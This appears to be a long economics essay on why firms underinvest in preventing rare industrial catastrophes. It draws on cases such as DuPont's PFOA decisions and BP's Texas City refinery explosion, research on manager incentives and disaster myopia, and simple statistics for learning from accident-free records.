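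The law did not end the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells, and that at least eight had burst with brine since October 2024. Large firms can also sell old wells to companies that may never pay to seal them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that those earning the least were especially likely to be sold, often to smaller firms. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) found that, among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later. Lower costs may let a small firm keep an old well going for longer, which would explain some of the sales but not why wells that had already stopped producing were left open.

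The Superfund and Texas studies are mainly about pollution, which happens often enough for economists to count. Neither shows how firms prepare for an accident that might happen once in a thousand years. Firms could have a stronger incentive to skimp on preventing such an accident, because many subsidiaries could pay for a $43 million cleanup but very few could pay for a $10 billion explosion. However, regulators are also likely to watch a plant that could kill hundreds of people more closely than a leaking landfill, and the plant's managers may fear prison.

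### How DuPont could afford to pay and still come out ahead

A wealthy firm can also avoid paying for much of the harm it does if its victims take decades to discover the cause. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) studies the chemical company DuPont, using thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

From 1951 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1984 the company found it in the local tap water. That May, executives met to consider whether to stop using PFOA, install an incinerator to cut emissions, or continue with no new controls. They chose the last option and more than doubled production.

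The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put its total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate that continuing without it caused at least $369 million in harm, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and ignoring environmental damage. So the incinerator was well worth buying for society as a whole.

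DuPont eventually paid or committed about $1.1 billion in settlements, medical monitoring and penalties, but nearly all of this came in 2005 or later, and the largest payment, $670 million, came in 2017. In 1984, US Treasury bills paid 9.8 percent interest, so a dollar due in thirty-three years was worth less than five cents. Discounted at that rate, the total came to about $100 million. Spending $18.8 million to avoid it would therefore have paid off for DuPont's shareholders only if the chance of being caught and punished was above about 19 percent.

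Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it must have been lower than 19 percent, because the victims needed several strokes of luck. A family connection led them to a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew where to look. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising they could come out in court. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers then used settlement money to get tens of thousands of residents tested, which produced the evidence linking PFOA to disease. If these four events were independent and each had even odds, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

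That argument probably makes detection look less likely than it was. Almost any chain of events seems improbable when someone lists every link afterwards, and other victims might have found the truth in some other way. The 19 percent figure also leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation. If the executives had expected that damage to cost as much as the legal penalties, the break-even chance of being caught would have been about 9 percent. But the calculation assumes that the incinerator would have prevented the whole penalty, including the part for decades of earlier emissions. If it had prevented only half, buying it would have paid off only if the chance of being caught was at least 38 percent.

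The executives may also have misjudged the danger. A memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important findings and that people inside the company called PFOA its "number one legal issue". When DuPont scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". But we would expect the same decision from a firm that would bear only a small part of the harm.

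Delayed payment and a low chance of being caught reduce care, just as a shortage of assets does. Suppose the owner of the plant in the earlier example could pay the full $10 billion, but had only a 50 percent chance of being made to, twenty years after the accident. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the owner would treat the accident as costing about $1.9 billion. The owner would spend $4.5 million a year on care instead of $7.8 million, and an accident would be about five times as likely as it should be.

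A plant explosion is much harder to hide than a chemical in tap water. Shapira and Zingales expect the threat to a company's reputation to deter it well when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and badly when harm is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. A rich company that runs a refinery should therefore expect to pay for an explosion, though perhaps after years in court. A company might not have to pay if its product poisoned people slowly, or if it released something that investigators could not trace.

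### Rich firms that had disasters anyway

BP paid tens of billions of dollars for the Deepwater Horizon disaster and stayed in business, and everyone knew the well was BP's. So limited assets and the chance of escaping detection don't seem to have given it much reason to neglect safety.

The spill does not contradict Shavell's model, since even ideal care leaves some risk. The large drillers in Texas had better environmental records than the small ones, but their records weren't perfect either. If BP did spend too little on preventing the spill, the reason must be something other than an inability to pay for the damage. It may have underestimated the chance of a blowout, or expected a much smaller bill.

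Some firms also seem to care more about bankruptcy than the model implies, like the oil company that gave up deepwater drilling because it could not have survived a large spill. A risk-neutral firm in Shavell's model would have found drilling more attractive for that reason, since other people would have borne part of the loss. The company's managers may have been worried about their own jobs or disliked the idea of destroying the firm.

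Limited liability therefore explains underinvestment best when the firm is small or a subsidiary, or when the harm is too large for any firm to cover. It explains less about a company like BP, where managers made the safety decisions but shareholders paid the bill. At DuPont, the shareholders' eventual losses had little effect on the people who had been in charge. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time news about PFOA began to come out, the main figures from the 1980s had died, had retired or were never mentioned in the press.

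## Do the managers who set safety budgets bear the consequences?

A refinery may run for forty years, but its managers usually move on after a few. Suppose the refinery has a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophic accident each year. A manager who stays for five years has a 2.5 percent chance of being in charge when one happens. Over the refinery's forty years, the chance of at least one such accident is 18 percent.

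Suppose also that a safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, reducing the expected harm across everyone affected by $25 million a year. If an accident would end the manager's career and cost them $10 million in future pay, the safeguard is worth roughly $120,000 to them over five years, because it cuts their chance of that loss from about 2.5 percent to about 1.2 percent. But if their bonus is 1 percent of whatever the refinery saves, going without the safeguard earns them $150,000 over the same period, and the first payment comes this year.

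So even a company rich enough to pay for the accident could lack a safeguard its shareholders would want. The manager also loses the same career whether the accident kills five people or five thousand, much as a judgment-proof firm loses the same assets in any accident that bankrupts it.

The gap is wider for maintenance, because neglected pipes and gauges can take years to fail. Suppose each year of a maintenance cut adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident from the following year on. Over five years, the manager who made the cut has about a 3.5 percent chance of facing an accident, compared with 2.5 percent without the cut. The next manager inherits a refinery with a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident. Even if they stop the decline immediately, their chance over five years is 4.9 percent. The first manager gets credit for all the savings in the first five years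 but bears less than a third of the added risk over the ten years.

This argument assumes that the manager's bosses either can't see the decline or don't blame the manager for it. It also applies less to a founder who controls the company and expects to run it for decades.

### Paying for what can be measured

Bonuses can make the problem worse, because a company can measure costs every month but can't measure an accident that didn't happen. Economists usually model pay by assuming that a company can't observe an employee's effort and so pays for results. In the simplest models the employee has one task, but in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) the employee has several.

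Suppose a manager divides their effort between cutting costs and preventing accidents, and the company has no usable measure of prevention. Let B₁ be the value to the company of one more hour spent on cutting costs, and B₂ the value of one more hour spent on prevention. Let k be the number of hours of prevention that the manager gives up for each extra hour spent on costs. In the model, the best bonus rate for cost savings is

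b = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + N)

where N is larger if the manager dislikes risk more or if measured costs depend more on luck.

Suppose an hour spent cutting costs saves the company $1,000, an hour spent on prevention reduces its expected losses by $3,000, and each extra hour on costs takes half an hour from prevention. Each hour that a bonus shifts into cost-cutting would then save $1,000 but add $1,500 to expected losses, so a flat salary would be better than any bonus for savings. If each extra hour took only six minutes from prevention, a bonus would make sense, but a smaller one than if the manager had no other task. The model can therefore explain fixed wages even in jobs where the company measures output well and employees respond strongly to incentives.

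The case for a flat salary assumes that managers will do some prevention without extra pay, out of conscience or professional pride, and that prevention competes with production for their attention. But good maintenance can both prevent explosions and keep a refinery running, so a bonus for reliable production might also improve safety.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* uses the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which could lead them to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Similarly, if a company pays managers to reduce something it can count, such as injuries or overdue repairs, they may neglect other aspects of safety.

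### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of fuel. A drain valve stayed closed for more than three hours while liquid filled a tower. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, a faulty gauge showed less than nine feet of liquid while the level was rising towards 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented into the open air, and about 7,600 gallons escaped in just under two minutes. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people, all in or near work trailers, and injured 180.

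The board found that cost had discouraged managers from replacing the drum with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. A flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

At the board's urging, BP also set up and paid for an outside review of its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. It concentrated on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and releases from industrial plant, rather than on falls, cuts and other personal injuries.

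Maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery fell for years under Amoco, which merged with BP at the end of 1998, and by 1999 it was 41 percent below its 1992 level. BP's chief executive, John Browne, then told the merged company's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least another 25 percent. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the head of one BP refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, partly by cutting inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. It also went from two control-room operators to one for the area that included the octane unit, and in 2003 it gave the remaining operator another unit to watch.

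BP's leaders had plenty of warning about the Texas City refinery. In 2002 its new director found the equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which counted more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years, warned of a major accident, and recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance. About two months later, the head of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". In 2004 a fire at Texas City did $30 million of damage, and two other accidents killed three workers. Late that year, BP asked for another 25 percent cut, this time in the next year's capital budget. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it reversed. Texas City had just made more than $1 billion in profit, the most of any BP refinery.

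The refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that the plant would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The unit exploded eight days after the plan was issued.

### Eight managers in six years

The Texas City refinery had eight plant managers in the six years before the Baker Panel reported, an average of nine months each. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion said they had never seen so many leadership changes in so short a time. They also reported that managers paid close attention to budgets and personal injuries, which counted for or against them while they were in charge. Letting equipment deteriorate to save money was more acceptable, because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

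That is almost exactly the tenure argument. It comes from people who had interviewed 112 employees and surveyed more than a thousand before the disaster, so hindsight can't explain it. But the managers may not have expected to leave so soon. The Panel thought most of the turnover came from BP's repeated attempts to reorganise the refinery and nearby chemical plants.

Short tenures can also harm safety even when nobody deliberately neglects the future. The Panel was mainly concerned that workers need time to learn to trust a new manager, and that each new manager arrives with different priorities. BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, had five managers in six years, and many workers saw it as a training ground for people on their way to other jobs.

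Three of the five refineries (Texas City, Toledo, and Whiting, Indiana) changed managers often, and at all three the Panel found that BP had failed to build trust between workers and management. It found more trust at Carson, California, and Cherry Point, Washington. However, BP had bought both from another oil company, ARCO, and the Panel understood that their good safety cultures largely dated from before the sale. Five refineries are too few to separate the effect of turnover from the effect of the previous owner.

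BP told the Panel that the next managers of Texas City and Toledo would stay for at least five years. That would give them more time to win workers' trust, but a manager who spent five years at the refinery in the first example would still have a 97.5 percent chance of leaving before any accident.

### What the bonuses rewarded

In the years before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, half of the bonus there depended on costs and a tenth on safety. The Chemical Safety Board found that for 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the formula was the rate of recordable injuries, which doesn't include deaths. BP's managers raised the refinery's bonus scores even though three workers had died in 2004.

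A change to the bonus formula at Texas City comes close to a test of the multitask model. The refinery kept a list of process-safety tasks that it had promised to complete after audits and accidents, and until 2003 the share completed counted towards bonuses. That share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager said that it had declined since the measure was dropped from the formula. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the change in bonuses may not explain the whole fall.

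In mid-2004, the injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was its "best ever". BP executives considered stepping in but decided not to, because injuries were falling. Injury rates are poor evidence about the risk of an explosion, but the Panel concluded that the executives sincerely believed otherwise. If so, they misjudged the risk, and tying their pay to long-term results would not have corrected the mistake.

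Browne doesn't fit the tenure explanation well either. He ordered the 25 percent cut in 1999 and was still chief executive when the refinery exploded six years later.

### Was cost-cutting to blame?

Carolyn Merritt, the chairman of the Chemical Safety Board, said that cost-cutting, pressure to produce and a failure to invest had steadily worsened safety at BP's refinery. BP disagreed, and a spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not named budgets as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

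The Baker Panel concluded that BP had not always provided enough resources for process safety, but it found too little information to say whether the company had ever intentionally withheld safety money to cut costs. BP's budgets had no separate line for safety, historical records were missing, and most of the plant managers from 2000 to 2004 had left. The head of refining told the Panel that he had never known BP to refuse money for a known safety problem, but he admitted that some refineries had received too little investment.

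If plant managers asked for less than they needed, executives in London could have underfunded the refinery without ever turning down a safety request. The Panel wondered whether managers had done this because they thought their bosses wanted small requests, or because they expected a reward for cutting costs. According to at least one senior manager, progress towards the 25 percent cut was part of every plant manager's performance contract.

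Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and BP had aimed to close that gap. The refinery's maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to repairs after breakdowns. The Panel noted that the most reliable refineries often don't spend the most on maintenance. A refinery that puts off cheap repairs can end up spending more and still be less safe. A manager who leaves before the breakdowns may therefore look thrifty without having saved the company money.

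### Earnings targets and injuries

There is little direct evidence on how managers' tenure affects safety. There is better evidence on a related pressure, the need to meet the profit forecasts that stock-market analysts publish for listed companies. Even a small shortfall can hurt a company's share price. eBay's dropped 22 percent after the company missed the forecast for one quarter of 2004 by one cent. An executive trying to meet this quarter's forecast has a much shorter horizon than one who expects to leave in five years.

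Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 percent said their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said it might delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. The survey asked about hypothetical choices and grouped maintenance with other spending, so it doesn't show how many would cut maintenance that mattered for safety.

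In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched the injury records of individual workplaces to the earnings of 868 American firms from 2002 to 2011. Injury rates were higher at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they put the difference at roughly 12 percent. This pattern suggests that the effort to meet forecasts caused some of the injuries, because if injuries simply rose when business was bad, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the highest rates.

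Caskey and Ozel found signs that heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which could include training and supervision, contributed to injuries at firms that just met forecasts. The link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised workers' compensation costs more, and among firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, managers had more immediate reasons to worry about injuries. Some other difference between firms that just meet forecasts and the rest could explain the results, but this pattern is what one would expect if managers neglect safety mainly when the consequences are slow to reach them.

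*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak. Managers at firms with more analysts were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. So outside scrutiny might improve safety in general, even if safety worsens for a while when a forecast is just within reach.

### Injuries after private equity buyouts

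Owners with short horizons do not always neglect safety. Private equity firms, for example, buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces at 244 listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 with others of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent relative to the comparison group.

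Government inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer violations after buyouts, so the companies weren't just hiding injuries. In interviews, executives said the improvement came from changes in how the companies operated, including closer monitoring.

The new owners seem to have benefited. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. An owner who plans to sell therefore has a reason to invest in safety if buyers will pay for the results. Buyers can check an injury rate after a year or two, but they have no such record for the chance of an explosion.

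The buyout results may support the idea that earnings pressure is harmful, because a company that leaves the stock market no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts. After a buyout, injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and at those with large shareholders who traded often. A 2018 draft by Cohn and colleagues reported no fall in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private. In the later version, they call any conclusion about short horizons speculative because the companies may have differed in other ways.

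Injuries fell less when the chief executive changed, which is the study's closest result to a test of turnover. This would fit the view that new leadership disrupts safety, but buyers may also be more likely to replace the chief executive of a company in poor shape.

All of these studies count ordinary injuries. At Texas City, the injury rate improved while the equipment that could cause an explosion got worse. The studies are therefore better evidence that managers respond to short-term pressure than that such pressure makes catastrophic accidents more likely.

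### What managers lose after a disaster

Executives sometimes suffer after disasters, so they should have some reason to prevent them. In January 2007, days before the Baker Panel published its findings, Browne announced that he would retire early. Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that Browne insisted the two were unrelated. His successor, Tony Hayward, lost the job within months of the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. TEPCO's former executives spent years in court after Fukushima.

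Such threats work better the more a manager stands to lose. The manager in the first example would have bought the safeguard if an accident would have cost them more than about $12 million. Some chief executives have that much future pay at stake, and a plant manager might consider prison or the guilt of causing deaths at least as bad. But the threats work only on managers who believe the risk is real. Executives who trusted the falling injury rate at Texas City had no reason to fear for their careers.

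The penalty can also fall on the wrong person. Whoever is in charge on the day of the accident is the easiest to blame, even if someone else cut the safety budget years earlier. The manager in charge of the Texas City refinery at the time of the explosion on 23 March 2005 had commissioned the survey that exposed the refinery's problems and had argued for a bigger budget.

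## Why does a long quiet period make disaster seem less likely?

The threat of losing a career or a company deters only managers who believe an accident could happen, and after decades without one, some may stop believing it. The economists Guttentag and Herring called this "disaster myopia" and offered an explanation for why it happens in banks (*Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, 1986).

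Their hypothesis combines two mental shortcuts. With the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Examples get harder to recall as time passes after a disaster, so the danger seems to shrink. The threshold heuristic is the habit of ignoring any probability below some low level. Ballesteros and Kunreuther also suspected that managers do this.

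Together, the two shortcuts make the perceived probability of a crisis fall for years and then drop to zero, even if the real danger has not changed. Meanwhile the bank makes riskier loans and keeps less in reserve, so it becomes less prepared as the last crisis fades from memory.

Guttentag and Herring's main example was lending to foreign countries. Foreign bonds sold in the United States had no major default from 1920 to 1930, but by 1937, 84 percent of the bonds issued in that period were at least partly in default. Four decades later, most of the bankers who remembered these defaults were no longer in banking. Citibank's yearly losses on foreign loans in the 1970s averaged only 0.29 percent, compared with 0.70 percent on domestic ones. By December 1982, four months after a debt crisis broke out, nine big American banks had claims on Brazil worth 49 percent of their capital and on Mexico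 worth another 45 percent.

Guttentag and Herring list several conditions that encourage disaster myopia, mostly by giving firms less reason to pay for information that might correct it:

- Managers think they can get out quickly if the danger grows. Banks made short loans for this reason, but a country can't repay all its lenders at once.
- The firm expects the government to rescue it.
- Pay depends on short-term results, and managers change jobs often.
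- The risky business looks profitable, and competitors who ignore the danger can undercut a firm that allows for it.

They admit that nobody can conclusively demonstrate disaster myopia, because nobody can prove that a bank took too much risk, and a bank that did might have had other reasons. They compare diagnosing it to recognising a disease by its symptoms before anyone has found the germ. One symptom is that a firm has no information about how badly a shock would hurt it. TEPCO had this symptom until it ordered its tsunami calculation, but a company might also have delayed the calculation because it feared the answer.

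### How quickly should a rational person relax?

It can be reasonable to worry less after a quiet period. Suppose someone thinks a certain kind of disaster happens about once in 50 years, but isn't sure. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. With a shape of 1 and 50 years of "pseudo-data", the person reasons as if they had already watched for 50 years and seen one disaster. If they then watch for n more years and see k disasters, their new estimate of the yearly rate is

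(1 + k) / (50 + n)

After 25 quiet years, firms should expect one disaster every 75 years, and after 100 quiet years, one every 150. The estimated risk keeps falling but never reaches zero.

The next table compares this person with someone who starts with the same estimate but ten times as much evidence, and with someone who ignores any yearly chance below 1 percent.

| Quiet years | One disaster in 50 years of pseudo-data | Ten disasters in 500 years of pseudo-data | First person, with a 1 percent threshold |
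|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 25 | 1 in 75 | about 1 in 53 | 1 in 75 |
| 100 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 60 | zero |

The first two people are both reasoning correctly, although one relaxes much faster than the other. A one-third fall in a manager's estimate over 25 quiet years would therefore not be enough to show bias. Guttentag and Herring concede in a footnote that when shocks are far apart, a rational learner behaves like someone using the availability heuristic. They add that the learner's estimate eventually reaches zero, but that can't happen in this example. A 1-in-150 chance of losing $10 billion is still an expected loss of $67 million a year, but a manager who rounds the chance down to zero would spend nothing to prevent it.

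Quiet years should matter even less when the accident is rarer. Suppose the manager of the plant with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion accident gives that estimate as much weight as if it came from 1,000 years of records with one accident. After forty years without an accident, the estimate should fall only to 1 in 1,040. The $3 million safeguard is worth buying as long as the yearly chance is above 6 in 10,000, and it would take about 667 quiet years for the estimate to fall that far. Even if the manager had started with a tenth as much evidence, it would take 67. Ten quiet years are therefore not enough reason by themselves to drop the safeguard.

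### When the danger itself changes

These calculations assume that the real danger stays the same. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a plain that floods about once every 25 years. If the land and climate are stable, a few centuries of records will give a good estimate of the risk. Economies, however, can change a great deal between crises, so old records are a poorer guide.

In the 1970s, bankers could argue that the defaults of the 1930s no longer mattered because the International Monetary Fund now lent to countries in trouble. But if the world had changed that much, the quiet 1950s weren't a very good guide either. If the first person in the table gave each year 2 percent less weight than the year after it, the quiet years would never count for more than 50 years in total, so the estimate would never fall below 1 in 100. Similarly, twenty safe years at a refinery with new pipes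 don't show that it is safe once the pipes have corroded.

Using only recent data can make a danger look much smaller than it is. Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, argued in the speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* that banks had based their risk models on an unusually calm decade. Over the long run, British economic growth had varied four times as much as it did in that decade, and inflation seven times as much. Regulators required banks to test themselves against the kind of shock that comes once in 25 years. The worst result for growth in the 25 years before 2007 was a fall of 1.4 percent, but the average once-in-25-years result over the full historical record was a fall of 3.8 percent. Some bankers may have believed that the economy had become permanently calmer, but they could have used the older figures to check what would happen if it hadn't.

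### Homeowners after floods

One way to look for bias is to check whether concern fades faster than the evidence justifies. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, did this for American households using flood insurance records. The federal government sets the price of this insurance, and a flood does not change it, so a rise in the number of policies afterward suggests that people have become more worried.

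The number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of a large flood and was 9 percent above its old level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable. Gallagher compared this with the behavior of a rational learner who knew the county's floods since 1958 and gave each one equal weight. Such a learner would react less to a new flood, because it adds little to decades of records, and the reaction would fade more slowly. The results fit better if homeowners give less weight to older floods.

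Insurance coverage may also fall back after a flood because new residents replace people who remember it. On average, about 5.5 percent of a county's residents were new each year, and newcomers may know nothing about earlier floods. Gallagher found that a model in which people learn only from floods since they arrived could also match the pattern. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Coverage stayed up longer in towns with shrinking populations, which have fewer newcomers, but it did not differ clearly between counties with high and low migration. If a company changes managers as often as BP's Texas City refinery did, knowledge of a past disaster could leave with them, even if no employee forgets it.

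Insurance purchases in towns that had not flooded are better evidence of bias. When one of these towns shared a local television market with a flooded town, its residents increased their insurance by about a third as much as people in flooded towns. The increase was no larger when the two places had similar flood histories, although someone trying to learn about their own risk should have paid more attention to floods in similar places.

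### Firms near hurricanes

Companies have risk managers and committees that households don't, so they might be expected to make fewer mistakes of this kind. To find out, *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) examined how much cash, which companies hold partly to get through emergencies, American firms kept after 15 major hurricanes between 1989 and 2008. From a sample of 11,948 firms, it compared those headquartered just outside a disaster area with those farther away. A nearby hurricane did not make another one more likely, so a well-informed company had no reason to change its plans.

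The nearby firms nevertheless increased their cash by about 1.1 percent of total assets, or $15 million on average. The increase peaked two to three quarters after the hurricane and was gone within two years. Nearby firms also became more likely to mention hurricane risk in their official filings, but this faded too.

Dessaint and Matray worked out how a rational manager might have behaved. The manager first estimates a 6 percent annual chance of a hurricane, give or take 3 points, and raises the estimate to 7.5 percent after seeing one. A quiet year then lowers it only to 7.41 percent. By their calculation, half the increase would disappear after 8.3 quiet years and, at the same pace, all of it after nearly seventeen. The actual firms' cash holdings returned to normal in 21 months.

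Dessaint and Matray also argue that the firms initially overreacted. A hurricane cost an affected firm about $14 million on average, so a 6 percent chance of one meant an expected loss of less than $1 million, far below the $15 million they set aside. This comparison is a little unfair because the firms still had the money and gave up about 3.7 percentage points of interest on it, or roughly $550,000 a year. Investors seemed to think the cash was wasted, since they valued each extra dollar at 29 cents less than at other firms. But the speed of the reversal is stronger evidence of bias than the size of the reserve.

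Disruption to the local economy probably doesn't fully explain why nearby firms increased their cash after the hurricane, although some might have needed it for that reason. Companies that were vulnerable to hurricanes but an average of 444 miles from the disaster also increased their cash. Firms near a hurricane for the third time or more showed no reaction, although any damage to the local economy should have affected them too.

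The study is less clear about whether companies prepare too little in quiet times, which matters more for underinvestment. If $15 million was too much, the amount they held before the hurricane may have been about right. Dessaint and Matray report that firms facing a yearly hurricane risk below about 10 to 15 percent usually held no more cash than firms elsewhere. They may have ignored the danger, but firms in different places also differ in other ways. Setting aside cash for two years is also much easier than rebuilding part of a refinery, so a safety measure that takes years to install might lose support before it is finished.

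### Banks before 2007

The evidence is weaker for banks themselves. Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, looked for disaster myopia in data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They measured risk by dividing a bank's liquid assets, which it can sell quickly, by its long-term liabilities. By this measure, banks took increasing risk from the mid-2000s until 2007, then less in 2008 and 2009. Banks that took more risk in one year also tended to take more in the next. Cornand and Gimet concluded that the crisis showed evidence of disaster myopia.

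The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the study included no data on what bankers believed. Its results also link risk-taking to rising house prices, strong economic growth and low interest rates, any of which could have tempted banks that knew the danger. The measure of risk-taking is questionable too, because a bank's score rises both when it replaces long-term borrowing with short-term borrowing, which makes it more fragile, and when it builds up cash, which makes it safer. The data cover only eight years and one crisis, which is too little to show that risk-taking depends on how long ago the last crisis was.

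*Expectations and Credit Slumps* (Falato and Xiao, 2022) uses better data on beliefs. The US Federal Reserve asks large banks every year how well they expect their loans to perform, and Falato and Xiao compared the answers from 2005 to 2020 with what happened. Banks that had been too pessimistic tended to remain so over the next two years, and this helped keep lending low long after the 2008 crisis. Being too pessimistic after a crisis is the reverse of disaster myopia, and it fits the idea that bankers give too much weight to recent experience. But the survey told banks to assume that the economy would develop as most forecasters expected, so their answers are weak evidence of how likely they thought another crisis was.

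### Neglecting risks that aren't rare

Recent good news may matter more than the time since the last disaster. *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) proposes that investors ignore bad outcomes, even fairly likely ones, because they have recently had good news. The theory relies on representativeness, the habit of giving too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely.

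Suppose investors initially think a loan has a 20 percent chance of going bad. In the model, one piece of good news would lower a rational investor's estimate to 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A biased investor then multiplies these odds by a number δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.1, the odds become 1 to 90, and the perceived chance of a loss is about 1 percent. If δ is zero, the investor stops thinking about losses at all.

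The investor with δ at zero ignores bad news while there is less than one piece of it for every nine pieces of good news. Above that level, the investor becomes certain that the loan will fail. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that this could explain why investors reacted little to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in early 2008 but panicked when Lehman Brothers failed that September.

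Gennaioli and colleagues' model might describe Texas City better than disaster myopia does. Executives there could remember fatal accidents from the year before the explosion, but good news about injury rates reassured them. However, the model was written about investors, and the short paper proposes a theory without testing it.

### Or did the banks expect a rescue?

Banks may also have seen the danger and decided it wasn't their problem. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, held seminars with banks and asked why their stress tests were so mild. According to Haldane, one banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run severe ones. In a shock that bad, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to save the bank anyway.

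We can't tell from one banker's remark, which Haldane recounted after the crisis, how common this attitude was. If banks took risks mainly because they hoped to be rescued, we would expect the biggest banks to have taken the most risk, since governments are least willing to let them fail. Cornand and Gimet found more risk at smaller banks, but their measure is too unreliable to settle the question.

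Guttentag and Herring thought that expecting a rescue could both worsen banks' disaster myopia and lead them to take too much risk even if they judged the odds correctly. Owners of a dangerous plant can rarely count on the government to save their company, but limited liability can have a similar effect.

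## What can a firm learn from accidents that never happen?

A manager would learn little about catastrophic accidents from a plant's own record, even with a perfect memory and no hope of a rescue. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident each year, and another, with better safeguards, has a 1-in-5,000 chance. The first has a 98.0 percent chance of going twenty years without an accident, and the second has a 99.6 percent chance. Both will very likely have perfect records, even though the first is five times as dangerous.

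If someone started with no idea which of the two plants they were watching, twenty years without an accident would make them only 50.4 percent sure that it was the safer one. Reaching 95 percent would take about 3,700 years without an accident. An accident would be far more informative, since it would make them about 83 percent sure that they were watching the dangerous plant.

A company therefore can't judge these plants' managers by their results. If the better safeguards cost $3 million a year, head office will see two plants without accidents, one of which has spent $60 million more over the twenty years.

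### The rule of three

If a plant has run for n years without an accident, its owner can be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of one is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from asking how high the yearly chance p could be before such a clean record became a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A firm that has run ten plants for thirty years without an accident has 300 accident-free plant-years. From that record alone, it can conclude only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 100 per plant-year.

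The $3 million safeguard in the earlier examples is worth buying if the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident is above 6 in 10,000. Ruling that out with 95 percent confidence from the record alone would take 5,000 plant-years without an accident. The manager who could drop the safeguard after 667 quiet years needed only a best estimate below that level, which is much easier to reach. A hundred plants could accumulate 5,000 plant-years in half a century, but combining their records assumes that the plants are all alike and haven't changed. Even if each plant's yearly chance of an accident were only 1 in 5,000, low enough to do without the safeguard, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one accident in that time, so the industry would usually fail to prove that it was safe enough.

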